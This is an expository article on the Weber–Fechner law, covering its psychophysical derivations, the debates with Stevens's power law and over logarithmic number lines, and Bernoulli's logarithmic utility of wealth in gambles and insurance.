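# The Weber–Fechner law as a model of relative gains and losses in economics and decision theory

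## Weber's law, Fechner's law and where the logarithm comes from

The Weber–Fechner law combines two statements about how people sense physical quantities such as weight, light and sound. In the 1830s the anatomist Ernst Heinrich Weber found that people notice the relative size of a change. In 1860 the physicist and philosopher Gustav Theodor Fechner argued that the strength of a sensation grows as the logarithm of the stimulus. Economists and game theorists later used Fechner's formula to describe how people judge gains and losses relative to a usual or average amount.

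A star adds the same amount of light to its patch of sky at noon as at midnight, but people can see it only at night because the daytime sky is much brighter. Fechner (1987) used this example in *My own viewpoint on mental measurement (1887)*, a translation of excerpts from his last paper on the subject, and remarked that no effort of attention makes the star visible by day.

### Weber's law and the just-noticeable difference

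Weber worked with weights, lines and tones. In *Ueber den Tastsinn* ("On the sense of touch"), he summarised his Latin treatise of 1834, reporting that under the best conditions a person can still tell 15 ounces from 14. The same was true of 15 and 14 half-ounces, and of 15 and 14 drams, although a dram is only an eighth of an ounce. Similarly, people could just distinguish a 100-millimetre line from a 101-millimetre one. They missed a smaller difference at that length, but easily saw the same difference between lines about 4 millimetres long.

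Under Weber's law, which generalises these findings, the smallest change a person can reliably notice is a fixed fraction of the starting level. If I is the starting level and ΔI the smallest noticeable change, then ΔI/I = w, where w is the Weber fraction. Weber's figure for w was 1/14 for weights, or about 7%. At that fraction, a person holding 14 ounces notices one more ounce, but a person holding 28 needs two more to notice a difference, and a person holding 56 needs four.

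The fraction differs between senses. Weber put it at about one part in a hundred for the length of lines and one in two hundred for the pitch of tones, both much smaller than for weight. It also depends on the conditions. People judged weights far less accurately with the hand resting on a cushion than when they lifted them, and their accuracy fell as the delay between the first weight and the second grew.

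"Reliably" also needs a definition, because an observer who compares the same two weights many times will not always give the same answer. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, attributed just-noticeable differences to this inconsistency. The just-noticeable difference, or JND, is the smallest change in a stimulus that a person detects with a chosen probability. An experimenter picks a probability p between one half (pure guessing) and one, then finds how much heavier a second weight must be for the observer to call it heavier in that share of trials. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, describes a similar method in Fechner's own experiments. Fechner repeatedly compared the weights of two containers, with himself as the only subject, and used a normal distribution to represent the probability of a right answer.

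The choice of p has a large effect on the Weber fraction. Suppose that an observer picks the 15-ounce weight over the 14-ounce weight in 75% of trials, and that the share of right answers follows a normal curve, as Fechner assumed. The same observer then has all of the following just-noticeable differences at 14 ounces:

| Required share of right answers | Just-noticeable difference | Weber fraction |
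|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.19 ounces | 1.3% |
| 60% | 0.38 ounces | 2.7% |
| 75% | 1.00 ounce | 7.1% |
| 90% | 1.90 ounces | 13.6% |

Textbooks often give 1/40 as the Weber fraction for weights. A criterion of about 59% would give that figure for this observer, so a Weber fraction means little without the criterion behind it. Weber's law is the claim that, whatever the criterion, the fraction stays the same as the starting level changes. It holds approximately over a middle range of intensities, and Fechner conceded that it seems to fail altogether for very weak and very strong stimuli.

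### Two derivations of Fechner's law

Weber's law concerns which changes people detect. Fechner wanted a formula for the strength of the sensation itself, S, as a function of the stimulus I. The derivation that most textbooks repeat comes from chapter 16 of his book of 1860, in which Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics*, combined two premises. Equal relative increases in the stimulus produce equal increases in sensation, and, so long as both are very small, an increase in sensation is proportional to the increase in the stimulus. Together they give

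dS = k · dI/I,

where dI is a tiny increase in the stimulus, dS the resulting increase in sensation, and k a constant that depends on the units. Multiplying I and dI by the same number leaves dS unchanged, which satisfies the first premise. Doubling dI while I stays put doubles dS, which satisfies the second.

The next step is to add up all the tiny increases from the threshold I₀, the weakest stimulus that produces any sensation, to the stimulus in question. In calculus this means integrating 1/I, and the result is Fechner's law:

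S = k · ln(I/I₀).

Sensation is proportional to the logarithm of the stimulus divided by its threshold, so it is zero at the threshold. For readers without calculus, Fechner pointed to a table of common logarithms. A 10% increase, whether from 10 to 11, from 100 to 110 or from 1,000 to 1,100, always raises the logarithm by 0.0414. Adding a fixed amount raises it less when the starting number is larger. Adding 10 to 10 raises the logarithm from 1 to 1.3010, while adding 10 to 1,000 raises it only from 3 to 3.0043.

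If each just-noticeable step multiplies one of Weber's weights by 15/14, it takes about ten steps to get from 14 ounces to 28 and another ten to get from 28 to 56, although the second doubling adds twice as many ounces.

Chapter 17 of the German original contains another derivation, which later psychologists largely forgot. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, brought it back to notice. It makes no use of just-noticeable differences or of calculus. It starts from the dissimilarity that a person feels between two stimuli a and b, with b the larger, and makes two assumptions about it:

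- The dissimilarity depends only on the ratio b/a, so that it equals F(b/a) for some function F.
- Dissimilarities add up along the scale, so that for a third and still larger stimulus c, the dissimilarity between a and c is the sum of the one between a and b and the one between b and c.

Putting the two together gives

F(c/b) + F(b/a) = F(c/a).

Writing x for b/a and y for c/b turns this into F(x) + F(y) = F(xy): multiplying the ratios adds the dissimilarities. Very few functions can do that. Setting y equal to x shows that F(x²) = 2F(x), and repeating the step shows that F(xⁿ) = nF(x) for every whole number n. The same reasoning run backwards covers roots, so the rule holds for every fractional power as well. Since a dissimilarity is never negative, F cannot fall as the ratio grows, and this leaves only one possible value for the powers that lie between the fractions. The solution is

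F(x) = K · log x,

with K a positive constant. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy had solved equations of this type in 1821, and Fechner knew the result. Cauchy assumed a continuous function. Later mathematicians showed that weaker conditions will do, and Dzhafarov and Colonius note that non-negativity alone is enough. Some such condition of regularity is necessary, because without one the equation also has wildly erratic solutions that could not describe anybody's sensations.

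### What Weber's law leaves open

Neither derivation relies on Weber's law alone. An experiment on just-noticeable differences shows which pairs of weights an observer can tell apart, but not how large a noticeable difference feels.

Suppose, as a counterexample, that the felt heaviness of a weight grew as its square root. Going from 14 ounces to 15 would then add 0.13 units of sensation, and going from 56 to 60 would add 0.26. Both increases are one just-noticeable difference by Weber's law, yet the second would feel twice as large. If the random error in the observer's judgements grew in proportion to the sensation, this observer would confuse exactly the same pairs of weights as one whose sensations followed a logarithm, so no amount of discrimination data could tell the two apart.

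Deriving the logarithm from Weber's law requires an assumption about what counts as an equal step of sensation. The usual assumption is that every just-noticeable difference feels the same size anywhere on the scale. Luchetti lists a second, that these steps can be added like physical units, and reports that Fechner's contemporaries attacked both assumptions for lacking independent evidence.

Fechner's last paper contains his answer. He thought that a total consisting of two equal parts is twice as large as either, whether the parts are sensations or weights. He treated equality as a matter of observation and took his main evidence from astronomy. Astronomers had long sorted stars by eye into classes of magnitude, so that the step from second to third magnitude looked as large as the step from third to fourth. When later observers measured the light with instruments, they found that these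 equal-looking steps were roughly equal ratios of light intensity. Fechner also cited experiments in which an observer adjusts the brightness of a surface until it appears to lie midway between a darker and a lighter one.

This supports the logarithm better than any number of threshold measurements, because the observers directly judged how large the differences felt. But it covers only brightness, and other senses may behave differently. In the twentieth century the psychologist S. S. Stevens used similar direct judgements to argue for a power law instead of the logarithm.

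### Is the derivation faulty?

Critics also charged Fechner with a plain mathematical error. In their telling, he began with finite just-noticeable steps. Each step adds a fixed amount of sensation C, and each corresponds to a fixed relative change w, so that

ΔS = (C/w) · ΔI/I.

So far this only relates two constants. On this account, Fechner then used his second premise, which he called an auxiliary principle, to replace the finite steps with infinitely small ones, and integrated. In 1886 the physicist Elsas pointed out that the result contradicts its own starting point. In the finished formula, one just-noticeable step adds a sensation of (C/w) · ln(1 + w), which is slightly less than C. This is 0.966 C for Weber's fraction of 1/14 and 0.995 C for a fraction of 1/100. The psychologists R. Duncan Luce and Ward Edwards renewed the criticism in 1958, aiming mainly at the auxiliary principle.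 They redefined the task as finding a scale on which the distance between two stimuli determines the probability that an observer tells them apart.

Dzhafarov and Colonius answer that the critics refuted a derivation Fechner never gave. He often used "Weber's law" to mean the principle that felt dissimilarity depends only on the ratio of two stimuli, rather than Weber's finding about thresholds. If that principle holds and F is smooth, then for a ratio very close to one the dissimilarity is proportional to the relative increase dI/I, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. The auxiliary principle is a clumsy statement of this fact, and the equation dS = k · dI/I follows without using just-noticeable differences. The mismatch Elsas pointed out shrinks with the Weber fraction, which an experimenter can make as small as desired by setting p close to one half.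 Shortly before his death, Fechner had replied similarly that the two formulas agree only if the fraction is small enough.

The wording of chapter 16 favours this reading. Fechner there describes Weber's law as the rule that the difference in sensation stays constant when the relative difference between the stimuli does, which is a statement about felt differences, not detection. The older reading has some basis, though, because Fechner later wrote that he had started from just-noticeable differences in the *Elements*. Luchetti, writing thirteen years after the defence, still presents the scale as built from just-noticeable differences that Fechner assumed to be equal. Dzhafarov and Colonius attribute much of the confusion to Fechner's habit of using one name for two principles.

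The defence is mathematically sound, but it now depends entirely on the ratio principle, which is no more self-evident than the equality of just-noticeable differences. Dzhafarov and Colonius themselves ask why, without Weber's law, dissimilarity should not depend on the difference between two stimuli, or on the difference between their square roots. They regard the logarithm as one case of a broader method, in which a researcher measures how sensitive people are at each point of the scale and adds up the sensitivities. The sum is a logarithm when sensitivity is proportional to 1/I, and a power function when sensitivity falls more slowly, as a smaller power of 1/I.

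### From stimuli to payoffs

Unlike a lifted weight, a printed sum of money has no just-noticeable difference in Weber's sense, because anyone who can read can tell 2,000 euros from 2,001. The part of the theory that applies most directly to money is the ratio principle, the hypothesis that the felt difference between two amounts depends on their ratio. The derivation from chapter 17 therefore suits economics better than the familiar one, because it does not use thresholds.

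A payoff, x, is the amount that a person receives from a decision, a job or a game. The reference level, r, is the amount against which the person judges it, such as the average payoff in a group, present wealth or a usual price. Two measures of the gap between them recur throughout the literature. The relative deviation is

δ = (x − r)/r,

which is the ordinary percentage difference written as a decimal. The log ratio is

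ln(x/r) = ln(1 + δ).

If average pay is 2,000 euros a month and someone earns 2,200, the relative deviation is 0.10 and the log ratio 0.095. The two are close whenever the payoff is close to the reference level, and they part company further away:

| Payoff (reference level 2,000) | Relative deviation | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.75 | −1.386 |
| 1,000 | −0.50 | −0.693 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
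| 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.693 |
| 8,000 | 3.00 | 1.386 |

The reference level in the log ratio plays the same role as the threshold in Fechner's law. The threshold lies at the bottom of the scale, and Fechner had to interpret the negative values below it as unconscious sensations. Because the reference level usually lies somewhere in the middle, a negative log ratio just means that the payoff is below the reference level. The payoff and the reference level must both be positive. As the payoff approaches zero, the log ratio falls without limit, and a loss of money, entered as a negative payoff, has no log ratio.

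The log ratio does not depend on the units. Counting in cents multiplies 2,200 and 2,000 by a hundred and leaves their ratio at 1.1, just as 15 and 14 drams have the same ratio as 15 and 14 ounces. A change of currency, or inflation that raises every payoff by the same factor, also leaves the log ratio unchanged. Adding the same sum to every payoff changes it. If everyone receives an extra 500 euros, the person on 2,200 has 2,700 against an average of 2,500, and the log ratio drops from 0.095 to 0.077 although the gap is still 200 euros.

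The log ratios of successive changes add up to the log ratio of the total change. If pay rises by 10% twice, from 2,000 to 2,200 to 2,420 euros, each rise has a log ratio of 0.0953, and their sum, 0.1906, is the log ratio of 2,420 to 2,000. Relative deviations also depend only on the ratio, but they do not add up, since the two rises sum to 20% and the total rise is 21%. Differences in euros add up but depend on more than the ratio. By Cauchy's argument, a regular measure that has both properties must be a logarithm.

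On a log scale, a doubling and a halving cancel. If pay goes from 2,000 to 4,000 and back, the log ratios are +0.693 and −0.693, which sum to zero. The relative deviations are +100% and −50%, which sum to +50% even though pay is back where it started. Similarly, a person with half the average payoff is as far below the average on the log scale as a person with twice the average is above it. A modeller who uses the log ratio to measure satisfaction therefore assumes that a halving hurts as much as a doubling pleases, and only observing how people react to their payoffs can show whether that is true.

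## Loudness and number: does sensation follow a logarithm?

Fechner's law holds only if the Weber fraction is constant and every just-noticeable step feels the same size. Experiments on hearing and vision cast doubt on both assumptions. Psychologists have also tested the law on number, the case closest to money, and still disagree about whether it holds there.

### Where Weber's law breaks down

Some judgements follow Weber's law closely. In *Percept of the duration of a vibrotactile stimulus is altered*, twenty people compared the durations of vibrations on the skin. The just-noticeable difference was 73 milliseconds for a vibration of 500 milliseconds, 124 for one of 1,000 and 194 for one of 1,500, so the Weber fraction stayed between 12% and 15%.

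*The Dynamic Range Paradox* compares two classic data sets on hearing that each cover more than 90 decibels, or a billionfold range of sound intensity. Weber's law was roughly right for noise but not for pure tones, where the Weber fraction falls steadily as the tone gets louder. Hearing researchers call this the "near miss" to Weber's law. A typical estimate is that the just-noticeable difference for a tone grows as the intensity to the power 0.9, rather than in proportion to it, so the Weber fraction halves with every thousandfold rise in intensity.

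This small deviation adds up over a wide range. If each just-noticeable difference counts as one step of sensation, as in the textbook version of Fechner's theory, the second thousandfold rise contains twice as many steps as the first, whereas a logarithm would make them equal. Over a narrow range the error is slight, because each doubling contains only about 7% more steps than the one before.

Larger deviations appear at the ends of the scale. Near the threshold of hearing the Weber fraction is much higher than elsewhere, and *Coding accuracy on the psychophysical scale* describes its fall with a formula that amounts to

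w(I) = w₁ + (w₀ − w₁) · √(I₀/I),

where I₀ is the threshold intensity, w₀ the fraction at the threshold and w₁ the plateau that it approaches for loud sounds. At 100 times the threshold intensity, a tenth of the excess over the plateau remains, and at 10,000 times only a hundredth. At the loud end, according to *Tuning of Human Modulation Filters Is Carrier-Frequency Dependent*, the near miss holds for a continuous 1,000-hertz tone up to 85 decibels, but tones that switch on and off behave irregularly above 90. Plack (1995), in *Referential coding and the "severe departure" from Weber's law*, describes a stranger case. People are worse at judging a very short, high-pitched tone at medium levels than at either low or high ones.

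Penconek (2025), in *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*, notes that the largest deviations from Weber's law in vision occur in dim light. The 2025 meta-analysis *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes* found that animals follow the law approximately on average, but individual data sets varied widely, and in a few of them larger magnitudes were easier to tell apart.

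### Stevens's power law

Thresholds do not show how large a step feels, so in the 1950s S. S. Stevens of Harvard set out to measure sensation directly by asking people to put numbers on it. *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (Stevens, 1958) describes his procedure, magnitude estimation. The experimenter plays a tone and calls its loudness 10, then plays other tones in irregular order, and the listener gives each a number in proportion to how loud it seems. A tone that seems twice as loud as the first gets 20. In another version, listeners choose their own starting number. Stevens recommended using the median answer because there is no limit to how far an occasional listener's answers may stray from the group's.

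The answers followed a power function,

S = k · Iᵃ,

where S is the sensation, I the stimulus, k a constant that depends on the units and a an exponent that differs from sense to sense. Stevens reported that this power law seemed to hold for at least 16 kinds of sensation. Under his law equal ratios of stimulus produce equal ratios of sensation, while under Fechner's they produce equal steps. Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law* lists these values among others:

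| Sensation | Exponent | A doubled stimulus multiplies the sensation by |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a target in the dark | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| Loudness of a tone, by sound pressure | 0.67 | 1.59 |
| Length of a line | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Heaviness of a lifted weight | 1.45 | 2.73 |

Sound intensity grows as the square of sound pressure, so the loudness exponent is about 0.33 when the stimulus is intensity, close to Stevens's figure of roughly 0.3. The exponents of 1 and above are the hardest to reconcile with Fechner's law, because a logarithmic curve always gets flatter as the stimulus grows. If the exponent for heaviness is right, increasing a weight from 28 to 56 ounces adds far more perceived heaviness than increasing it from 14 to 28.

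Stevens (1957), in *On the psychophysical law*, attributed the error to the assumption that all just-noticeable differences feel equal. With a Weber fraction of 10% and an exponent of 0.33, each noticeable step raises the sensation by 3.2%, which is 0.32 units when the sensation is 10 and 3.2 units when it is 100. Stevens found this growth only in sensations of "how much", such as loudness and heaviness. For pitch, which he classed as "what kind", noticeable steps felt approximately equal.

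Franz Brentano, a philosopher of Fechner's time, had already suggested that a just-noticeable step in sensation might be a fixed fraction of the sensation itself. Fechner's equation then becomes dS/S = a · dI/I, and adding up the steps gives Stevens's power function instead of a logarithm. *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* (2020) uses a generalised form of Brentano's idea to predict both loudness and just-noticeable differences, including those of people with cochlear implants. It drops Weber's law but keeps Fechner's plan to build a scale of sensation from thresholds.

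Stevens also distrusted midpoint judgements like those Fechner had cited. When listeners divided a 40-decibel interval into steps of equal loudness, they set the midpoint 5 to 8 decibels higher if they heard the tones in ascending rather than descending order, a three- to sixfold difference in intensity. He thought that people who sort stimuli into equally spaced categories are partly responding to how easily they can tell the stimuli apart, which makes the categories narrow at the low end and wide at the high end. Stevens renewed his attack on Fechner in 1960 and 1961. Dzhafarov and Colonius complain that many psychophysicists have since valued Fechner mainly for his methods of measuring thresholds.

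### Do ratings measure the sensation or the numbers?

Magnitude estimation assumes that the felt size of a number is proportional to the number, so that 20 feels twice as large as 10 and 200 twice as large as 100. *Stevens versus Fechner* disputes this. It argues that a listener who rates a tone is matching its loudness to the felt size of a number, which is also a sensation.

Suppose that both follow Fechner's law. The felt size of a number N is A · ln N, and the felt loudness of a tone is B · ln I. The listener picks N so that the two agree, apart from a constant C that depends on the starting number:

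A · ln N = B · ln I + C.

Dividing by A and taking exponentials gives

N = c · I^(B/A), with c = e^(C/A).

The ratings follow a power function although neither sensation does, and the exponent is only the ratio of two sensitivities. If instead Stevens is right and the power law also covers numbers, all his exponents are too high by a factor of 2.5, according to *Stevens versus Fechner*. The exponent for heaviness would fall from 1.45 to 0.58, and its curve would flatten out like the others.

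Stevens had hoped to avoid numbers by having observers adjust two sounds until the ratio of their loudnesses matched the ratio of two brightnesses. But the same algebra applies when brightness replaces number, so observers who matched differences on two logarithmic scales would produce the same settings as observers who matched ratios on two power scales. Stevens himself cited a loudness experiment suggesting that people may not be able to judge ratios separately from differences.

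Ratings therefore cannot rule out the logarithm unless we know something about how people perceive numbers. *What are we estimating* (2016) points out the further complication that power laws seem to fit pooled answers better than individual ones.

### A logarithmic number line

In *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law* (2003), the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argued that the mind places numbers on a logarithmic scale. He reasoned that number is a cleaner test than loudness or brightness because the ear and the eye often compress a stimulus before it reaches the brain. No sense organ compresses number in this way, yet Weber's law appears even when people compare written digits.

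His main evidence came from an experiment by Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller, who trained two monkeys to judge whether two sets of dots contained the same number. They recorded from neurons in the prefrontal cortex that each responded most strongly to one number. A neuron tuned to three, for example, responded somewhat less to two or four and not at all to one or five. The response curves were lopsided and varied in width when plotted against number on an ordinary scale, but they were symmetrical and equally wide on a logarithmic scale. The training had used only the numbers one to five, about equally often, so an exact and evenly spaced code would have served the monkeys better.

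The recordings were inconclusive because a logarithm fitted them only slightly better than a power function. Dehaene called for tests over a wider range of numbers.

He also doubted that behaviour alone could ever decide between the logarithm and its main rival, a linear scale whose noise grows with size. On the logarithmic scale, the mind represents a number n by ln n plus a random error of constant size, say 0.1. On the linear scale, it represents n by n itself plus a random error in proportion to n, say 0.1 · n. How often a person confuses two numbers depends on the gap between them relative to the error:

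| Numbers compared | Logarithmic scale: gap ÷ error | Linear scale: gap ÷ error at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 0.095 ÷ 0.1 = 0.95 | 1 ÷ 1.05 = 0.95 |
| 100 and 110 | 0.095 ÷ 0.1 = 0.95 | 10 ÷ 10.5 = 0.95 |

Both scales predict Weber's law, the logarithmic one because larger numbers lie closer together and the linear one because larger numbers are represented less precisely, so supporters of each have had to look for other arguments. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel prefers the linear scale because it makes sums and differences simple to calculate. Dehaene and the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux prefer the logarithmic scale because it covers a wide range of numbers with fewer neurons.

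### Numbers on a line in the Amazon

It seems possible to get around this by asking people where a number belongs on a line instead of which of two numbers is larger. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008), in *Log or linear?*, gave this task to 33 adults and children of the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words and little schooling. Each participant saw a line on a screen with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right. The experimenters then presented other numbers as dots, tones, Mundurucu words or Portuguese words, and the participant pointed to a place on the line for each. Training consisted of only two trials, using the numbers at the ends, and participants received no feedback. A separate block used a line from 10 to 100 dots.

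The Mundurucu put larger numbers further to the right but gave more room to the small ones. They placed 3 or 4 midway between 1 and 10, where the midpoint is 3.2 on a logarithmic scale and 5.5 on a linear one. Adding a logarithmic component improved the fit for every kind of stimulus, although only marginally for Portuguese words. Americans who did the same task spaced number words and small sets of dots evenly, but they too gave more room to the smaller numbers for tones and for sets of 10 to 100 dots, which are hard to count.

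Schooling led the most educated Mundurucu to space Portuguese number words evenly, but they still placed larger numbers closer together when the numbers were shown as dots or spoken in Mundurucu. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that people everywhere intuitively use a logarithmic number line and that the linear one is a cultural invention.

Researchers have since found counterexamples to the claim of universality. *More linear than log?*, a 2022 study, found that a straight line fit the answers of three- to five-year-olds better than a logarithm did. It also describes earlier work with the Yupno of Papua New Guinea, in which adults placed numbers only at the two ends of the number line.

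### Does the compression come from context?

Compressed answers may also have a cause other than a logarithmic scale. Cicchini, Anobile and Burr (2014), in *Compressive mapping of number to space reflects dynamic encoding mechanisms*, suggested that people who are unsure of a number lean on the numbers they have just seen. Their model makes each response a weighted average,

response = (1 − W) · current number + W · previous response,

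where the weight W rises with uncertainty about the current number. Suppose that the previous response was 40. Someone who now sees 3 dots is sure of the number and answers 3. Someone who sees 80 dots is unsure, gives the past a weight of 0.15 and answers 74. The top of the scale shrinks and the bottom stays put, which looks like a logarithm.

Cicchini and colleagues tested five adults with a number line from 1 to 100 dots. Answers shifted towards the previous number by about 8% on average, and by 12% when a second task distracted the participants. The following number had no effect, as expected. On an index that runs from 0 for a straight line to 1 for a pure logarithm, distraction raised the compression from 0.11 to 0.38. The averaging model had one adjustable constant, while a blend of line and logarithm had two. The averaging model still fitted slightly better than the blend with distraction,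 but slightly worse without it. Cicchini and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence at all for logarithmic coding of number in primate brains. This goes too far, since their experiment did not address Nieder and Miller's recordings.

In *Development of Numerosity Estimation*, Kim and Opfer examined the first trial, when no earlier number could influence the answer. If the 2014 explanation were complete, first answers should lie on a straight line. In two groups of adults, the index of compression was 0.60 and 0.70 on the first trial and fell to 0 and 0.18 by the last. In children aged five and six, it stayed close to 1 throughout. The compression was therefore present before any experience with the task, and in adults it largely disappeared with experience.

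In a follow-up, *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding* (2021), Cicchini, Anobile and colleagues confirmed the heavy compression on the first trial with 78 adults. Their revised explanation was that people draw uncertain answers towards a central value that they assume from the start. They then had 90 other people place colour patches, blurred with visual noise, on a line between two colours. The answers followed a logarithmic curve when there was more noise at the high end and an exponential curve when there was more at the low end.

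The colour experiment shows that uneven noise alone can produce a curved mapping, so the Mundurucu result can be explained without a logarithmic scale. But the experiment does not explain why people perceive large numbers with more noise than small ones. Either a logarithmic code with constant error or a linear code whose error grows with the number would produce this pattern.

*Endogenous precision of the number sense* (2026) found that people judged numbers less precisely when they expected a wider range of them. When people estimated numbers, a logarithmic code fitted the data clearly better than a linear one. When they had to tell numbers apart, the two codes fitted about equally well, and which one fitted better depended on the method of analysis, much as Dehaene had predicted.

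### Separating the response from the noise

The rivalry between the two number scales is one case of a general problem, which Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, use to reconcile Weber with Stevens. They describe a sensation by two curves, the mean internal response M(I) to a stimulus and the size σ(I) of the random noise around it. A person notices a change when it shifts the mean by enough relative to the noise, so

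just-noticeable difference ∝ σ(I) / M′(I),

where M′(I) is the slope of the mean response. Weber's law requires this ratio to be proportional to I, and many pairs of curves satisfy that. A logarithmic mean with constant noise does, and so does a linear mean with noise that grows in proportion. A third pair imitates neurons that signal by the number of their electrical pulses, with a variance equal to the mean. In that case the mean must grow as the square of a logarithm.

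Once the thresholds are known, measuring one of the curves fixes the other. Zhou and colleagues assume that average ratings reveal the mean response. If ratings follow Stevens's law, then M = Iᵃ and the slope is a · Iᵃ⁻¹. For the just-noticeable difference to be proportional to I, the noise has to satisfy

σ ∝ I · Iᵃ⁻¹ = Iᵃ,

which makes it proportional to the mean response. This works for any exponent, from 0.33 for brightness to 3.5 for electric shock, so Weber's law and Stevens's can both be true. It also implies that ratings should scatter more widely as they get larger. Earlier experiments had found this, including one in which the scatter of loudness ratings was a nearly constant fraction of their mean.

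To go beyond the range where Weber's law holds, Zhou and colleagues used a noise formula taken from recordings of neurons. With it, they predicted ratings from thresholds for sweetness, saltiness, visual contrast and the loudness of a tone and of noise. The predictions matched the ratings well in all five cases. Predictions that assumed constant noise, as in Fechner's theory, were less accurate but generally better than those of the two remaining alternatives. The test was not very strict, because they adjusted three constants to fit the ratings they were predicting. The framework is also open to the old objection to Stevens that ratings do not show the mean response if people use numbers unevenly.

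Neuroscientists have not yet identified a single code behind Weber's law. Penconek examines the hypothesis that the law arises at the moment of choice, in a circuit where groups of neurons for the competing answers inhibit one another. Such a circuit could receive stimulus intensities on a linear scale and still produce the pattern of errors that Weber found. By contrast, *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* (2022) reports a logarithmic code for elapsed time in a brain region important for memory.

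Zhou and colleagues propose that when people compare two clearly different stimuli, the difference they feel is their sensitivity summed over the range between the two, as in Fechner's broader method. Wherever Weber's law holds, this sum gives a logarithm, whatever forms the mean response and the noise take separately. Stevens's law would then describe how people rate a single stimulus, and Fechner's how they judge the difference between two. Existing experiments seem to fit this division, but Zhou and colleagues say that it still needs testing. For judgements of payoffs, this proposal matters more than the choice of code, because a person who sets a payoff against the average is making a comparison, and the logarithm is more likely to be right for comparisons than for ratings of a single stimulus.

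## Bernoulli's gamble and the logarithmic utility of wealth

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithmic utility of wealth in a Latin paper of 1738, 122 years before Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics*. He used it to work out how much a gamble is worth to a particular person.

Mathematicians of the time valued a gamble at its expected value, which is the sum of the possible prizes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954 English translation), Bernoulli objected that this rule gives a gamble the same value for everyone. Suppose a very poor man gets a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, but he would be sensible to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price.

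### The St Petersburg game

Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas had thought of a harder case. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two ducats if it happens on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling the prize each time. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so every possible toss adds half a ducat to the expected value:

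½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ⅛ · 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

The sum is infinite, yet Nicolas thought that any reasonable person would gladly sell Paul's place in the game for 20 ducats. Later writers called this the St Petersburg paradox, after the city whose academy published Daniel Bernoulli's paper.

Bernoulli's solution was to average the utility of the prizes instead of the prizes themselves. He assumed that the utility of a small gain is proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. If x is wealth and y is utility, then

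dy = b · dx/x,

where b is a constant. Adding up the small gains from present wealth a gives

y = b · ln(x/a).

Bernoulli's utility function is Fechner's equation with wealth in place of the stimulus. The utility of a final wealth of x is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of x to present wealth, which serves as the reference level. Under this function, which economists call logarithmic utility, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

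Bernoulli supported the premise by comparing a man who owns 100,000 ducats with one who owns 100,000 half-ducats. A ducat matters as much to the first man as a half-ducat does to the second, so a gain of one ducat gives the second man twice as much utility. Bernoulli admitted exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom. He also counted earning power as wealth, so a beggar who would not give up begging for less than 100 ducats has 100 ducats of wealth by his definition.

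With logarithmic utility, the St Petersburg game is worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about three to someone with ten ducats, four to someone with a hundred and six to someone with a thousand. For large fortunes, each doubling of wealth adds only half a ducat to the value. Nicolas's 20 ducats would therefore be a sensible price only for a player with nearly 300 billion ducats.

Other utility functions also resolve the paradox. The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer had solved it in a letter of 1728, which Bernoulli quotes. Cramer first supposed that prizes above about 17 million ducats give no extra pleasure, which reduces the game's value to 13 ducats. He then set utility equal to the square root of the prize and got a value of just under three ducats. Any utility curve that flattens quickly enough gives this game a finite value, but even with logarithmic utility, the expected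 utility would again be infinite if the prizes grew so fast that their logarithm doubled at every toss.

### What a gamble is worth

Suppose that a person who owns 100 ducats can buy a ticket that pays 100 ducats or nothing with equal probability. Its expected value is 50. After paying a price p, the buyer ends up with either 200 − p or 100 − p. The highest acceptable price makes the expected utility of buying equal to the utility of staying out:

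½ ln(200 − p) + ½ ln(100 − p) = ln 100.

This means that (200 − p)(100 − p) = 10,000, and the solution is p = 38.2 ducats.

At the seemingly fair price of 50 ducats, the buyer would end up with 150 ducats or 50. Gaining half of one's wealth has a log ratio of +0.405, but losing half has one of −0.693, because the remaining wealth would have to double to make up the loss. The average is −0.144, equivalent to a certain loss of 13.4 ducats. Bernoulli used the same figures to show that both players in a fair game can expect to lose utility.

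The highest acceptable price for this ticket rises with wealth:

| Buyer's wealth in ducats | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|
| 100 | 38.2 |
| 200 | 43.8 |
| 1,000 | 48.8 |
| 10,000 | 49.9 |

For a rich buyer, the price is almost the expected value. Bernoulli explained that a short enough stretch of his curve is nearly straight, so the old rule of valuing a gamble by its expected value remains approximately right for small stakes. However, people often turn down small gambles that they would accept if they followed this rule.

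He also applied the theory to insurance. A merchant ships goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to St Petersburg at a time of year when five ships in a hundred sink. The expected loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. By Bernoulli's calculation, the merchant should insure if the rest of his wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and someone with more than 14,243 rubles should be willing to sell the insurance. The contract can therefore leave both sides better off, which would be impossible if both valued it at its expected value. In another example, a merchant has 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats' worth of goods abroad, and one ship in ten sinks. The goods are worth 6,751 ducats to him on a single ship but 7,033 if he divides them between two.

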